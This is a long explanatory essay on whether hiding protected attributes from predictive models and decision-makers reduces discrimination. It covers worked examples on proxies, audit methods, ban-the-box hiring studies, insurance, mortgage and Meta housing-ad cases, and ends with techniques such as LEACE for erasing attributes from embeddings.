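A model that sees only the test score $X$ cannot adjust for group. The variance of $X$ is 2 and its covariance with the outcome $Y$ is 1.5, so the best weight is $1.5/2=0.75$. The group averages differ by 2 points on the test, so the masked model predicts a gap of −1.5. Two applicants who both score −1 get the same prediction, −0.5. The one from the disadvantaged group will earn a 0 and the other a −1, so the model underrates the first by half a point and overrates the second by the same amount.

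A single formula covers this case and the biased ratings. Let $Y=bX+dA$ plus random variation, and let $m$ be the difference between the groups' averages on $X$. Then

$$
\text{true gap}=bm+d, \qquad \text{gap after masking}=bm+dR^2.
$$

Masking shrinks the attribute's own contribution, $d$, but does not change $bm$. Shrinking $d$ narrows the gap if $d$ adds to it, as in the ratings, and widens the gap if $d$ offsets part of it, as in the admissions test. If the other inputs predict the attribute almost perfectly, $R^2$ is close to 1 and masking hardly changes the gap, which fits the results for Adult and the *Fairway* data sets.

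Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue more broadly against blinding algorithms to race. They think a preference for fairness should not change how anyone builds the predictor. A college that wants a fairer class should first get the most accurate prediction for each applicant, using race if it helps, and then act on its preference when it uses the predictions, for example by setting different admission thresholds for different groups. In an empirical example on college admissions, they show that including race can increase both equity and efficiency. The admissions test above illustrates one reason, which is that a college that knows the score means something different for one group can find strong applicants it would otherwise reject.

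*Protecting the Protected Group* constructs a case in which masking an input loses information and leaves both groups and the lender strictly worse off. In a simple version, a recent change of address usually means getting a new job among younger borrowers and losing one among older borrowers. Young people who have moved and old people who haven't repay 90 percent of the time, and everyone else repays 30 percent of the time. The four kinds of borrower are equally common, and the bank needs a repayment rate of 75 percent to break even. If the bank knows applicants' ages and who has moved, it lends to half of each age group. If it knows only who has moved, it lends to nobody, because the average repayment rate is 60 percent both for people who have moved and for people who haven't.

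That bank now satisfies fairness through unawareness, and its approval rates are also equal because they are all zero. A regulator who looked only at the gap in approval rates between the groups would miss the harm.

### The case for masking at a fixed threshold

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) offer the strongest recent defense of masking. They measure disparity by the share of each group that gets a favorable decision, rather than by average predictions. This choice matters because a threshold can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in decisions.

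In an extreme case, everyone in one group has a 51 percent chance of success, everyone in the other has a 49 percent chance, and a program accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50 percent. If the model uses group membership, the program accepts all of the first group and none of the second. If the groups are the same size and the model has no other information, hiding group membership gives everyone a prediction of 50 percent, so the program accepts everyone. The difference in acceptance rates falls from 100 percentage points to zero, while the share of correct predictions falls only from 51 to 50 percent.

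Höltgen and Oliver connect this to "model multiplicity", in which several models can be about equally accurate on the same task yet make very different decisions. In their example, four equally common types of people have success rates of 40, 40, 55 and 70 percent. One model groups the first three types, predicts 45 percent for them and accepts only the fourth. Another predicts the average of 51.25 percent for everyone and accepts everyone. Both are calibrated, meaning that among people who get a given prediction, the share who succeed matches it.

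They found that the risk is especially high with logistic regression, a common method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Across several data sets and types of model, their masked models were almost as accurate and treated the groups more equally. They also examined a program that used logistic regression to assign unemployed people to job training, and found that a masked model would have worked as well and been fairer, without an extra fairness constraint in training.

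These findings conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues let the decision-maker set a separate threshold for each group, which can correct whatever disparity the predictions create, while Höltgen and Oliver study a single threshold for everyone. A college or lender that isn't allowed to set separate thresholds has to influence the disparity through the model, so masking is worth testing there. It needs to be compared with the alternatives because the admissions example shows that masking can also make predictions less fair.

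### Which proxies are legitimate

A gap that remains after masking may be justified. For example, past accidents and car color may both differ between groups of drivers. A record of past accidents can still be a good reason to charge a driver more, but the color of a car doesn't cause accidents. Statistics alone can't always separate these cases, so Kusner and colleagues use a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others.

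A predictor is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have had the same probability distribution had the person belonged to another group, with everything the protected attribute affects changing accordingly. For example, if a person's race affected which neighborhood they live in, the comparison changes the neighborhood too. This is stricter than fairness through unawareness, which only requires that the predictor not use the protected attribute as an input. A predictor is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it relies only on variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly.

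In one example, an insurer wants to predict accidents and knows the color of each car. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and to have accidents. Members of a certain race also tend to buy red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group. Including race lets it work out how much of a preference for red comes from aggressive driving.

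Suppose preference for red is $X=2A+U$, where $U$ is aggressiveness, and the accident score is $Y=U$. Let $A$ again be 0 or 1 with equal odds, and let $U$ have a variance of 1. A model given both $X$ and $A$ learns to compute $X-2A$, which equals $U$, so its average prediction is the same for both groups. A model given only $X$ learns a weight of 0.5 and predicts a 1-point gap between the groups where none exists. Kusner and colleagues prove that, for linear models of this kind in general, regressing on $X$ alone is unfair and regressing on both $X$ and $A$ is fair.

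Putting the attribute back doesn't always make the model fair. Their next example is a city that uses arrest records to predict crime by neighborhood. Segregated housing means that race affects where people live, and heavier policing in some neighborhoods leads to more arrests there. A model trained on arrests will use neighborhood as a predictor whether or not race is an input, and neither version is counterfactually fair. Because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, even a model that predicts them accurately gives a biased estimate of crime.

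Whether a path in the diagram is fair can also be a moral judgment. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men. A standard explanation is that women applied more often to courses with high rejection rates. Kusner and colleagues regard this difference as acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course. They therefore define a version of their standard in which the designer lists the unfair paths from the attribute to the outcome, and the predictor may use variables that are not on those paths. Someone who thinks that pressure on girls at school shaped their later choice of course could put that choice on an unfair path.

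Insurance researchers use a test that doesn't need a causal diagram. If knowing $A$ would not improve the prediction once the insurer knows $X$, then masking $A$ changes nothing, and Lindholm and colleagues see no proxy discrimination in the price. This is the case $d=0$ in the formula above, where the whole gap is $bm$, the part that comes from the inputs' own relationship to the outcome. In Lindholm and colleagues' example, expected claims depend on only one input, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. Average prices still differ between groups, so the price fails statistical parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, even though they consider the price free of discrimination.

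When $d$ is not zero, an insurer can also remove the implicit guess by training a model on both $X$ and $A$, then averaging its predictions over $A$ with the same weights for everyone, such as each group's share of all customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes this "discrimination-free price" and notes that it equals the masked price when $A$ adds nothing to $X$. For the biased ratings, the method gives everyone −2 and the gap disappears. For the admissions test, it predicts $X+0.5$ for everyone, and the gap grows to −2, twice the true gap. This correction for unfair inference is therefore the wrong one when the problem is an unfair measure.

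Kusner and colleagues tested masking on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades, with race and sex either included as inputs or masked. When they simulated the same students with a different race, the masked model's predictions still shifted, though it was closer to fair than the full model. Neither model's predictions changed much with sex, because sex had little effect on the scores in this data. The typical error was 0.873 for the full model, 0.894 for the masked model, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models.

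Kusner and colleagues' test assumed that their causal model of the students was true. They acknowledge that such assumptions generally cannot be proven false, even with experimental data on every variable, because many different models fit the same observations. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) raises a different objection, that the standard largely amounts to demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that one implies the other under certain conditions, including in the red-car example. Anyone who finds demographic parity too strict for insurance may therefore have the same complaint about counterfactual fairness.

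### When hiding an input works

Masking an attribute removes its influence completely if the remaining inputs are independent of it. In that case $m$ and $R^2$ are both zero, so the predicted gap is zero however large $d$ is. For example, a model that predicts the biased ratings would give men and women the same average prediction if its inputs were independent of sex.

The remaining inputs, taken together, have to be independent of the hidden attribute, and checking them one at a time can miss a dependence. Suppose one input is a coin flip, and a second matches it for men and is its opposite for women. Each looks random on its own, but comparing the two reveals every person's sex. A better check is to train a separate model to predict the attribute from all the remaining inputs and see whether it beats chance.

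Developers can also remove the inputs that correlate with the attribute, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. Varley and Belle used a statistical model to find and adjust for dependence between the attribute and other inputs in a German credit data set. Compared with dropping sex alone, this greatly reduced the difference in how a classifier treated men and women, and accuracy barely changed. Lindholm and colleagues point out, however, that an insurer that keeps only inputs independent of the attribute may have to discard much of what it legitimately knows about risk. Researchers have also tried to erase the attribute inside a trained model.

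Masking can also work well when the decision-maker is a person whose bias depends on seeing the attribute. For the managers who marked women down by 4 points, the whole penalty disappears if the company removes names from the work before they rate it and nothing else reveals who did it. Kusner and colleagues mention experiments that randomize names on job applications. They interpret the randomization as changing how an employer perceives race rather than race itself.

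If the company instead hides sex from a model trained on that manager's old ratings, the model still recovers half of the penalty from the résumé score, because the penalty is already in the data. Hiding sex only changes which inputs the model can use to reproduce the ratings. A company with biased records may therefore gain more by having people rate the work again without names, which changes how the ratings are made, than by deleting a column.

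Even with people, whether hiding information works depends on what they wanted it for. Removing names from applications keeps an employer who dislikes an applicant's group from acting on the name. But an employer who is trying to predict something, such as whether the applicant has a criminal record, may guess from the remaining information, much as an accurate model does. This guessing is the main worry about "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms.

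### Auditing without the attribute

All of the checks above for whether masking worked require data on the masked attribute. Without that data, developers can't measure the gap between groups, estimate $d$ or see how well the other inputs predict group membership. A company that stops recording the attribute may therefore meet the standard without being able to tell whether it treats the groups differently.

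Such data is often missing. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) report in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that US credit card and auto loan companies had to show that their lending was not racially discriminatory but could not require applicants to state their race. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnic origin and religion, and that some people prefer not to share this information. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* that companies also avoid collecting it because they want to hold less personal data or fear bad publicity.

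Auditors then have to estimate the attribute from proxies, as the masked model does. US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Chen and colleagues note that this method supported a $98 million fine against a large auto lender, and that the case was controversial partly because the method appeared to exaggerate disparities.

In their example of how the exaggeration can arise, a rich neighborhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighborhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70 percent of the advantaged group and 30 percent of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns each person to the larger group in their neighborhood will count everyone approved as advantaged and everyone rejected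 as disadvantaged, and will report a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly toward both groups. A resident of the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one, which gives the correct gap of 40 points here. This works only because the lender treats people in the same neighborhood alike. Suppose it instead approves 80 percent of advantaged and 70 percent of disadvantaged applicants in the rich neighborhood, and 30 and 20 percent in the poor one. The true gap is then 30 points, but the weighted method gives 21.6, because neighborhood averages hide the unequal treatment of neighbors. Audits for racial discrimination are meant to detect this treatment, so an estimate that seems cautious may understate the gap most in the cases that matter.

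Fabris and colleagues try to estimate each group's share of the accepted and rejected applicants directly, without assigning a group to any individual. In their tests, this method estimated demographic disparity better than the earlier methods, including when the population had changed since the auditors collected their reference data. The method also reduces the risk that someone will use the audit tool to infer a particular person's race. The auditor still needs a separate sample of people whose groups are known.

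A simpler solution, where the law allows it, is to record the attribute but keep it out of the model. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance. Auditors can then compare actual outcomes by group, though people who decline to answer may differ from those who do.

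## What happened when employers, insurers and advertisers lost an input

Laws and court settlements have taken inputs away from employers, insurers and advertising platforms without changing their aims. The hiring cases below involve people reading job applications, while the mortgage and advertising cases involve trained models. Car insurance falls in between because people set prices using statistical models.

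### Employers and criminal records

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, but usually let them check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely than other applicants to have a record. But employers may instead guess who has a record, using clues such as the applicant's name.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after each place adopted a ban-the-box law in 2015. Each store received a pair of applications, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant (J-PAL, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*). The researchers randomly varied whether an applicant had a felony conviction,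 whether he had a high school diploma or a GED (an equivalency certificate), and whether he had spent a year out of work.

Before the laws, employers that asked about records called back 10.7 percent of Black applicants and 11.5 percent of white ones. The white applicants' advantage was 7 percent, too small to rule out chance. After those employers removed the question, they called back 10.4 percent of Black applicants and 14.8 percent of white ones, an advantage of 43 percent. (A 2016 draft put it at 45 percent, and some press coverage still gives that figure.)

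White applicants with records gained a lot from the change, and Black applicants with records gained much less. Black applicants without records lost a lot, because they could no longer show that they had no record. White applicants without records had no such loss.

Accurate guesses about who has a record cannot explain a change this large. When employers could see records, they called back 13.4 percent of applicants without one and 8.2 percent of applicants with one, a difference of 5.2 points. An employer who can't see records but guesses accurately would call back applicants at an average of those two rates, weighted by the chance that a man of the applicant's race has a record. For this to widen the racial gap by the observed 3.6 points, that chance would have to be 69 percentage points higher for Black men than for white men.

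The real difference is much smaller. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, cite an estimate that 32 percent of Black men born in 2001 will go to prison at some point, compared with 6 percent of white men. That 26-point difference would widen the callback gap by only about 1.4 points. More people have felony convictions than prison terms, but that is unlikely to account for the rest. Agan and Starr also conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of how often Black and white men have convictions.

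### The dispute over jobs

Callback studies can't measure hiring because fictitious applicants can't go to interviews. Doleac and Hansen studied employment instead, using a government survey from 2004 to 2014 and the different dates on which states and cities adopted these laws. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees, the group most likely to have been in prison recently. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 percent, among Black men in this group. It fell by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though that result was less certain.

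Some details fit the idea that employers were guessing who had a conviction. The laws did less harm to Black men in places where they made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not easily avoid them all. The harm was greater when unemployment was high and employers had more applicants. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have a recent conviction, became more likely to have a job.

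Shoag and Veuger (2021), in *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods*, reached a more favorable conclusion, that the laws raised employment by up to 4 percent in high-crime neighborhoods, where many residents have records. The gains were largest in government jobs and low-wage work. In a 2016 draft, they also reported that employers began asking for more experience. Black men still gained overall, while women, who are less likely to have a conviction, lost opportunities. Employers may have used experience as another substitute for the missing answer about criminal records, one that didn't work against Black men as a group.

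Doleac and Hansen object that the residents of those neighborhoods may have changed, and point out that the American Community Survey, which Shoag and Veuger used for some of their results, changed its employment questions in 2008. But their own result has since become less secure. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in the list of which places had adopted a law and when. After those corrections, the survey that Doleac and Hansen used still showed a similar loss of jobs, but the American Community Survey, which is much larger and better able to detect a loss of that size, showed no clear effect.

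The effect on employment is therefore uncertain. The callback results are stronger evidence that employers guessed, because Agan and Starr assigned race and criminal records at random and did not use this survey data.

Critics have also disputed what should follow from the findings. Doleac wanted states and cities to repeal the laws and give employers more information about whether people with criminal records were ready to work. Maurice Emsellem of the National Employment Law Project, which supports the laws, replied that unlawful discrimination was the real problem and that governments should enforce civil rights laws more strictly. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* reports both positions and notes that discrimination laws are hard to enforce. The law professor Noah Zatz, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences,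 Part I*, argues that even if the findings are correct, it is a mistake to blame these laws for racial inequality.

Evidence from other kinds of screening supports Doleac's point about information. She and Hansen cite a 2015 study by Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7 to 30 percent when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled Black men. A negative test let applicants disprove what an employer might have assumed. Bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 7 to 16 percent, according to the economics site Econofact.

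### From employers to trained models

The hiring experiment shows that when decision-makers lose an input but still want the information it gave them, they can turn to a proxy. It is a poor guide to the size of this effect in a trained model, because the employers guessed badly. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet J-PAL reports that applicants with a GED and those with a diploma had the same callback rate. A model trained on accurate conviction data would give the GED more weight and would not exaggerate the difference between races.

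A model trained on these employers' past callbacks would instead copy their exaggerated guess, like the model trained on managers' biased ratings. An employer can start guessing the day the question disappears, while a frozen model keeps its old weights until someone retrains it without that input.

### Sex and the price of car insurance

In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices because of their sex. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organization, had brought the case. Young men have more car accidents than young women, so insurers still had a financial reason to tell them apart.

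Occupation is one permitted input that could help replace sex. Suppose young men cost an insurer £1,000 a year on average and young women £600. Suppose also that there are only two occupations, equally common, one 90 percent male and the other 90 percent female, and that occupation has no effect on driving. The most accurate prices the insurer can set without using sex are £960 for the mostly male occupation and £640 for the mostly female one. Men then pay £928 on average and women £672, so £256 of the original £400 gap remains, or 64 percent, which is the $R^2$ from the earlier formula for masking.

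The ban also changes which women and which men pay more. A woman in the mostly male occupation now pays £960, although her expected claims are still £600. A man in the mostly female one pays £640, which is £360 less than his expected claims.

Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied UK car insurance prices before and after the ban and found evidence of this kind of shift among young drivers. Prices in mostly male occupations rose relative to those in mostly female ones. Occupation can also affect how much and when people drive, so prices could differ between occupations even if insurers weren't using occupation as a proxy for sex. A change in that price difference just after the ban is better evidence of a proxy, because the ban gave insurers a new reason to use occupation.

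### Race and mortgage models

When a lender replaces a simple model with a more flexible one, its predictions for different racial groups may move further apart, even though race is not an input. This may happen because the flexible model is better at reconstructing race from the other inputs, or simply because it is better at learning how those inputs relate to default.

Suppose borrowers take out small, medium or large loans, evenly spaced in size. The default rate is 2 percent for small and medium loans and 8 percent for large ones, whatever the borrower's race. Two racial groups are the same size. In the first, 80 percent of borrowers have medium loans, and in the second 20 percent do. The rest of each group is split evenly between small and large loans.

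A model that can only fit a straight line predicts default rates of 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5 percent for the three loan sizes. Its average prediction is 3.5 percent for each group. A flexible model learns the true rates, and its averages are 2.6 percent for the first group and 4.4 percent for the second. The gap between the groups' averages has grown from zero to 1.8 points, but knowing a borrower's race would not improve any of the flexible model's predictions.

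Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) examined both explanations in *Predictably Unequal?*, using US mortgage data. They compared traditional default models with machine learning models and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the change. In their simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups. They attributed this mainly to the models' flexibility and less to the models' ability to reconstruct race.

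One way to separate the effects of flexibility and reconstruction is to give race to both models. Inferring race then does little to improve the flexible model's predictions, so any remaining advantage comes mostly from flexibility. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because removing proxies for race can reduce reconstruction but, in the loan example, would also discard loan size, a real cause of the difference in defaults.

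### Meta's housing ads

Facebook once let advertisers choose who would see a housing ad by selecting traits related to race, sex and other protected attributes. After ProPublica reported in 2016 that this could allow discrimination, the company promised a system to catch and review such ads. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, it agreed to remove the options that described or related to protected groups.

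Facebook also changed its "Lookalike Audience" tool, which found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, "Special Ad Audience", was meant to do this without using attributes such as sex. Sapiezynski and colleagues tested both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* and found that demographic bias persisted.

Neither change affected how Facebook decided which people in the chosen audience would see an ad. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to test this by running pairs of ads with the same targeting, so that differences in who saw them would reflect Facebook's own choices. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that delivery was skewed by both sex and race in these tests.

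The skew arises in an auction. Each time a user could see an ad, the system scores every ad that targets that user by the formula

$$
\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{ad quality}.
$$

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an ad has a bid of 1 and a quality score of zero, and its estimated action rate is 3 percent for one group and 2 percent for another. Its total value is then 0.03 for the first group and 0.02 for the second, so it will win more auctions for the first group if competition is the same. This can happen even if the advertiser targets neither group and the model doesn't use race as an input, as long as the model can predict clicks from other information.

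The US government sued Meta in June 2022. The suit challenged Meta's targeting options, lookalike tool and delivery algorithms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta settled without admitting liability and paid a $115,054 penalty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to keep the limits on targeting, stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads, and build a system to correct who saw those ads.

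### Correcting who sees the ads

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. For each group $g$, let $e_g$ be its share of all the ads Meta recently showed to the eligible audience, and let $d_g$ be its share of the times Meta showed this particular ad. The "variance", which differs from the usual statistical meaning, is

$$
V=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g-d_g|.
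$$

If men and women each make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but 40 percent of the ad's showings go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is 10 percent. Meta would have to move a tenth of all showings from women to men to remove it.

The system changes the bid in the auction but leaves the estimated action rate alone. In the example above, raising the bid for the second group by half would give both groups a total value of 0.03, while cutting the bid for the first group by a third would give both 0.02. Either change removes the skew, but cutting the bid makes the ad lose more auctions.

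Unlike the earlier changes, this one requires Meta to measure the protected attributes. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, as US regulators have done with borrowers. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives only the latest variance for the ad and a numerical summary of the user, not the user's race or sex. To shift delivery between groups, it presumably has to rely on information in the summary that correlates with race and sex, so the proxy variables that made hiding these attributes ineffective now help to correct the result.

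The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay below a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that reviews the system, found that Meta met every target from May to August 2024. The results for ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times were:

| Measure | Target share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
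| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and did not run test ads, so Imana and colleagues ran an independent check. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as a hair product, golf and college courses, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to turn the system on. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records and balanced them by race and sex.

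In all 18 pairs that tested race, racial variance was above 10 percent with the system off and below 10 percent with it on. Variance by sex was already below 5 percent in most pairs, so the system had less to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, which tends to make those ads look close to the baseline. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the hair-product ad's showings with the system off and about 43 to 44 percent with it on, a change that doesn't depend on the estimated baseline.

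The settlement's targets covered only housing ads. Meta had volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads too, but it had much less effect on them. When Imana and colleagues declared the same hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55 to 60 percent of its showings.

With the system on, ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02 percent more. In four of six comparisons by race or sex, both groups saw the hair-product ad less, but the settlement's measure would still show an improvement. Philosophers and lawyers call it "leveling down" when a gap is reduced by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

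The measure also counts showings rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The targets give small and large ads the same weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all showings, so Meta could in theory meet a target of 81 percent of ads while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers don't show that Meta did this. They recommend measuring the number of people each ad reaches and setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

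They also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less, so reducing the skew didn't require losing reach. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes a larger change, in which platforms would ask users what housing, job and credit ads they want to see and act on the answers instead of on predicted relevance.

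The settlement's four-year term was set to end on June 27, 2026, and the court docket showed no early termination as of November 2025. Meta must run the system only during that term, and the government's promise not to bring a new housing discrimination case over the same allegations also lasts only that long.

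## Erasing an attribute inside a trained model

When a model's input is a photograph or the text of a job application, developers cannot remove the person's sex by deleting a column, because no single part of the input holds it. They can instead try to remove it from the embedding, the list of numbers the model converts the input into before making a prediction. Similar inputs have similar embeddings. BERT, a widely used language model, produces 768 numbers for each text.

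Researchers test whether an embedding encodes an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding alone. If the probe beats chance, a later stage of the system could use the attribute too. An eraser is a function that edits embeddings so that probes do no better than chance. It is a safety layer in the middle of the system, because it leaves unchanged what the later stage was trained to do.

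### Attributes that nobody supplied

An embedding can encode an attribute that wasn't in the model's input, even if the model wasn't trained to predict anything. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) uses a self-organizing map, a grid of typical profiles. Each person belongs to the profile closest to their data, and training moves that profile and its neighbors slightly toward the person. The embedding has three numbers, two for the person's place on the grid and one for their distance from the profile.

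The researchers built maps from 22 questions about ethics and morals in the World Values Survey, leaving out age. They used five countries, with 1,528 to 4,018 respondents in each. The distance's rank correlation with age ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. In 27,024 US census records, the correlations were 0.83 for age, 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains, even after the researchers deleted every column whose correlation with the attribute exceeded 0.3. No direction in five other common kinds of embedding had a correlation above 0.44.

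No single survey question had a correlation with age above 0.35, so the map must have combined many weak proxies. The distance measures how poorly a person fits any typical profile, which suggests that people's answers become steadily more or less unusual with age.

Bingham and colleagues also calculate how far such a correlation separates two groups. Suppose a share $p$ of people belong to one group, and some direction in the embedding has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ with group membership. The covariance is then $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the groups' averages, which gives

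$$
\text{gap}=\frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.
$$

With groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.8, the gap is 1.6 standard deviations. If a later stage's output can change by up to $L$ per unit of distance in the embedding, its group averages can differ by at least $L$ times that gap in the worst case. A stage that ignores this direction may treat the groups alike, so the bound describes only a risk of discrimination.

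### Early attempts at removal

One way to remove an attribute is to train the model against a probe, a second network that tries to predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to turn tweets into embeddings for a simple task, such as predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative. The probe learned to predict the author's race, gender or age from the embedding, and training penalized the first network when the probe succeeded. The race labels were estimates based partly on dialect. Each attribute had two groups of equal size, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

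The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 percent, which looked like complete removal. The researchers then froze the embeddings and trained a new network, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the attribute. It beat chance every time:

| Task and hidden attribute | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
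| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The embedding network only had to defeat the adversary it trained with, much as the Road Runner program only had to get past its Blocker. Larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One method deleted each gender-neutral word's component along the direction from "she" to "he". The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last coordinate, which users could drop. Both greatly reduced bias as measured along the he–she direction.

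The researchers took the 1,000 words that had been most gender-biased and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias for 92.5 percent of words with the first method and 85.6 percent with the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 and 96.5 percent accuracy, respectively. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

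### Removing every linear trace

The he–she direction was a person's guess at where gender is stored. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, find the directions from data instead, with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier, which adds up weighted coordinates, to predict the attribute.
2. Delete the part of every embedding that lies along the classifier's weights. The classifier now gives the same answer for every input.
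3. Train another linear classifier on what remains, and repeat until none beats guessing the most common group.

On word embeddings, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 percent.

The repetition can also destroy useful information. Suppose half the applicants are women, $A$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and $U$ is a skill unrelated to sex. The embedding has two coordinates, $2A+U$ and $U$. The first classifier recovers $A$ exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Deleting the direction it uses leaves only the sum of the coordinates, $2A+2U$, which still correlates with sex. The second round therefore deletes the sum, which also removes all information about the skill.

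*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method, least-squares concept erasure, that needs only one step:

$$
r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).
$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The method subtracts the result from the original embedding. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

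$$
r(x)=x-\frac{\delta}{R^2}\,(\hat{A}-\bar{A}),
$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' average embeddings, $\hat{A}$ is the best linear guess of $A$, and $\bar{A}$ is the average of $A$. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $A$ that the guess explains, as in the formula for masking. The guess averages $R^2$ higher for women than for men, so the subtraction removes exactly $\delta$ and leaves both groups with the same average embedding. In the example, the coordinates become $U+1$ and $U$, so the skill survives.

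LEACE changes the embeddings less, measured by mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that gives the groups equal averages. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

### What the guarantee covers

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor of the attribute beats the best constant prediction under any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error. The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser. *LEACE* proves that the guarantee holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

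Under a convex loss, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss from giving everyone in the group the group's average prediction. If the groups have the same average embedding, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for each group. A constant equal to that average therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor, which completes half of the proof.

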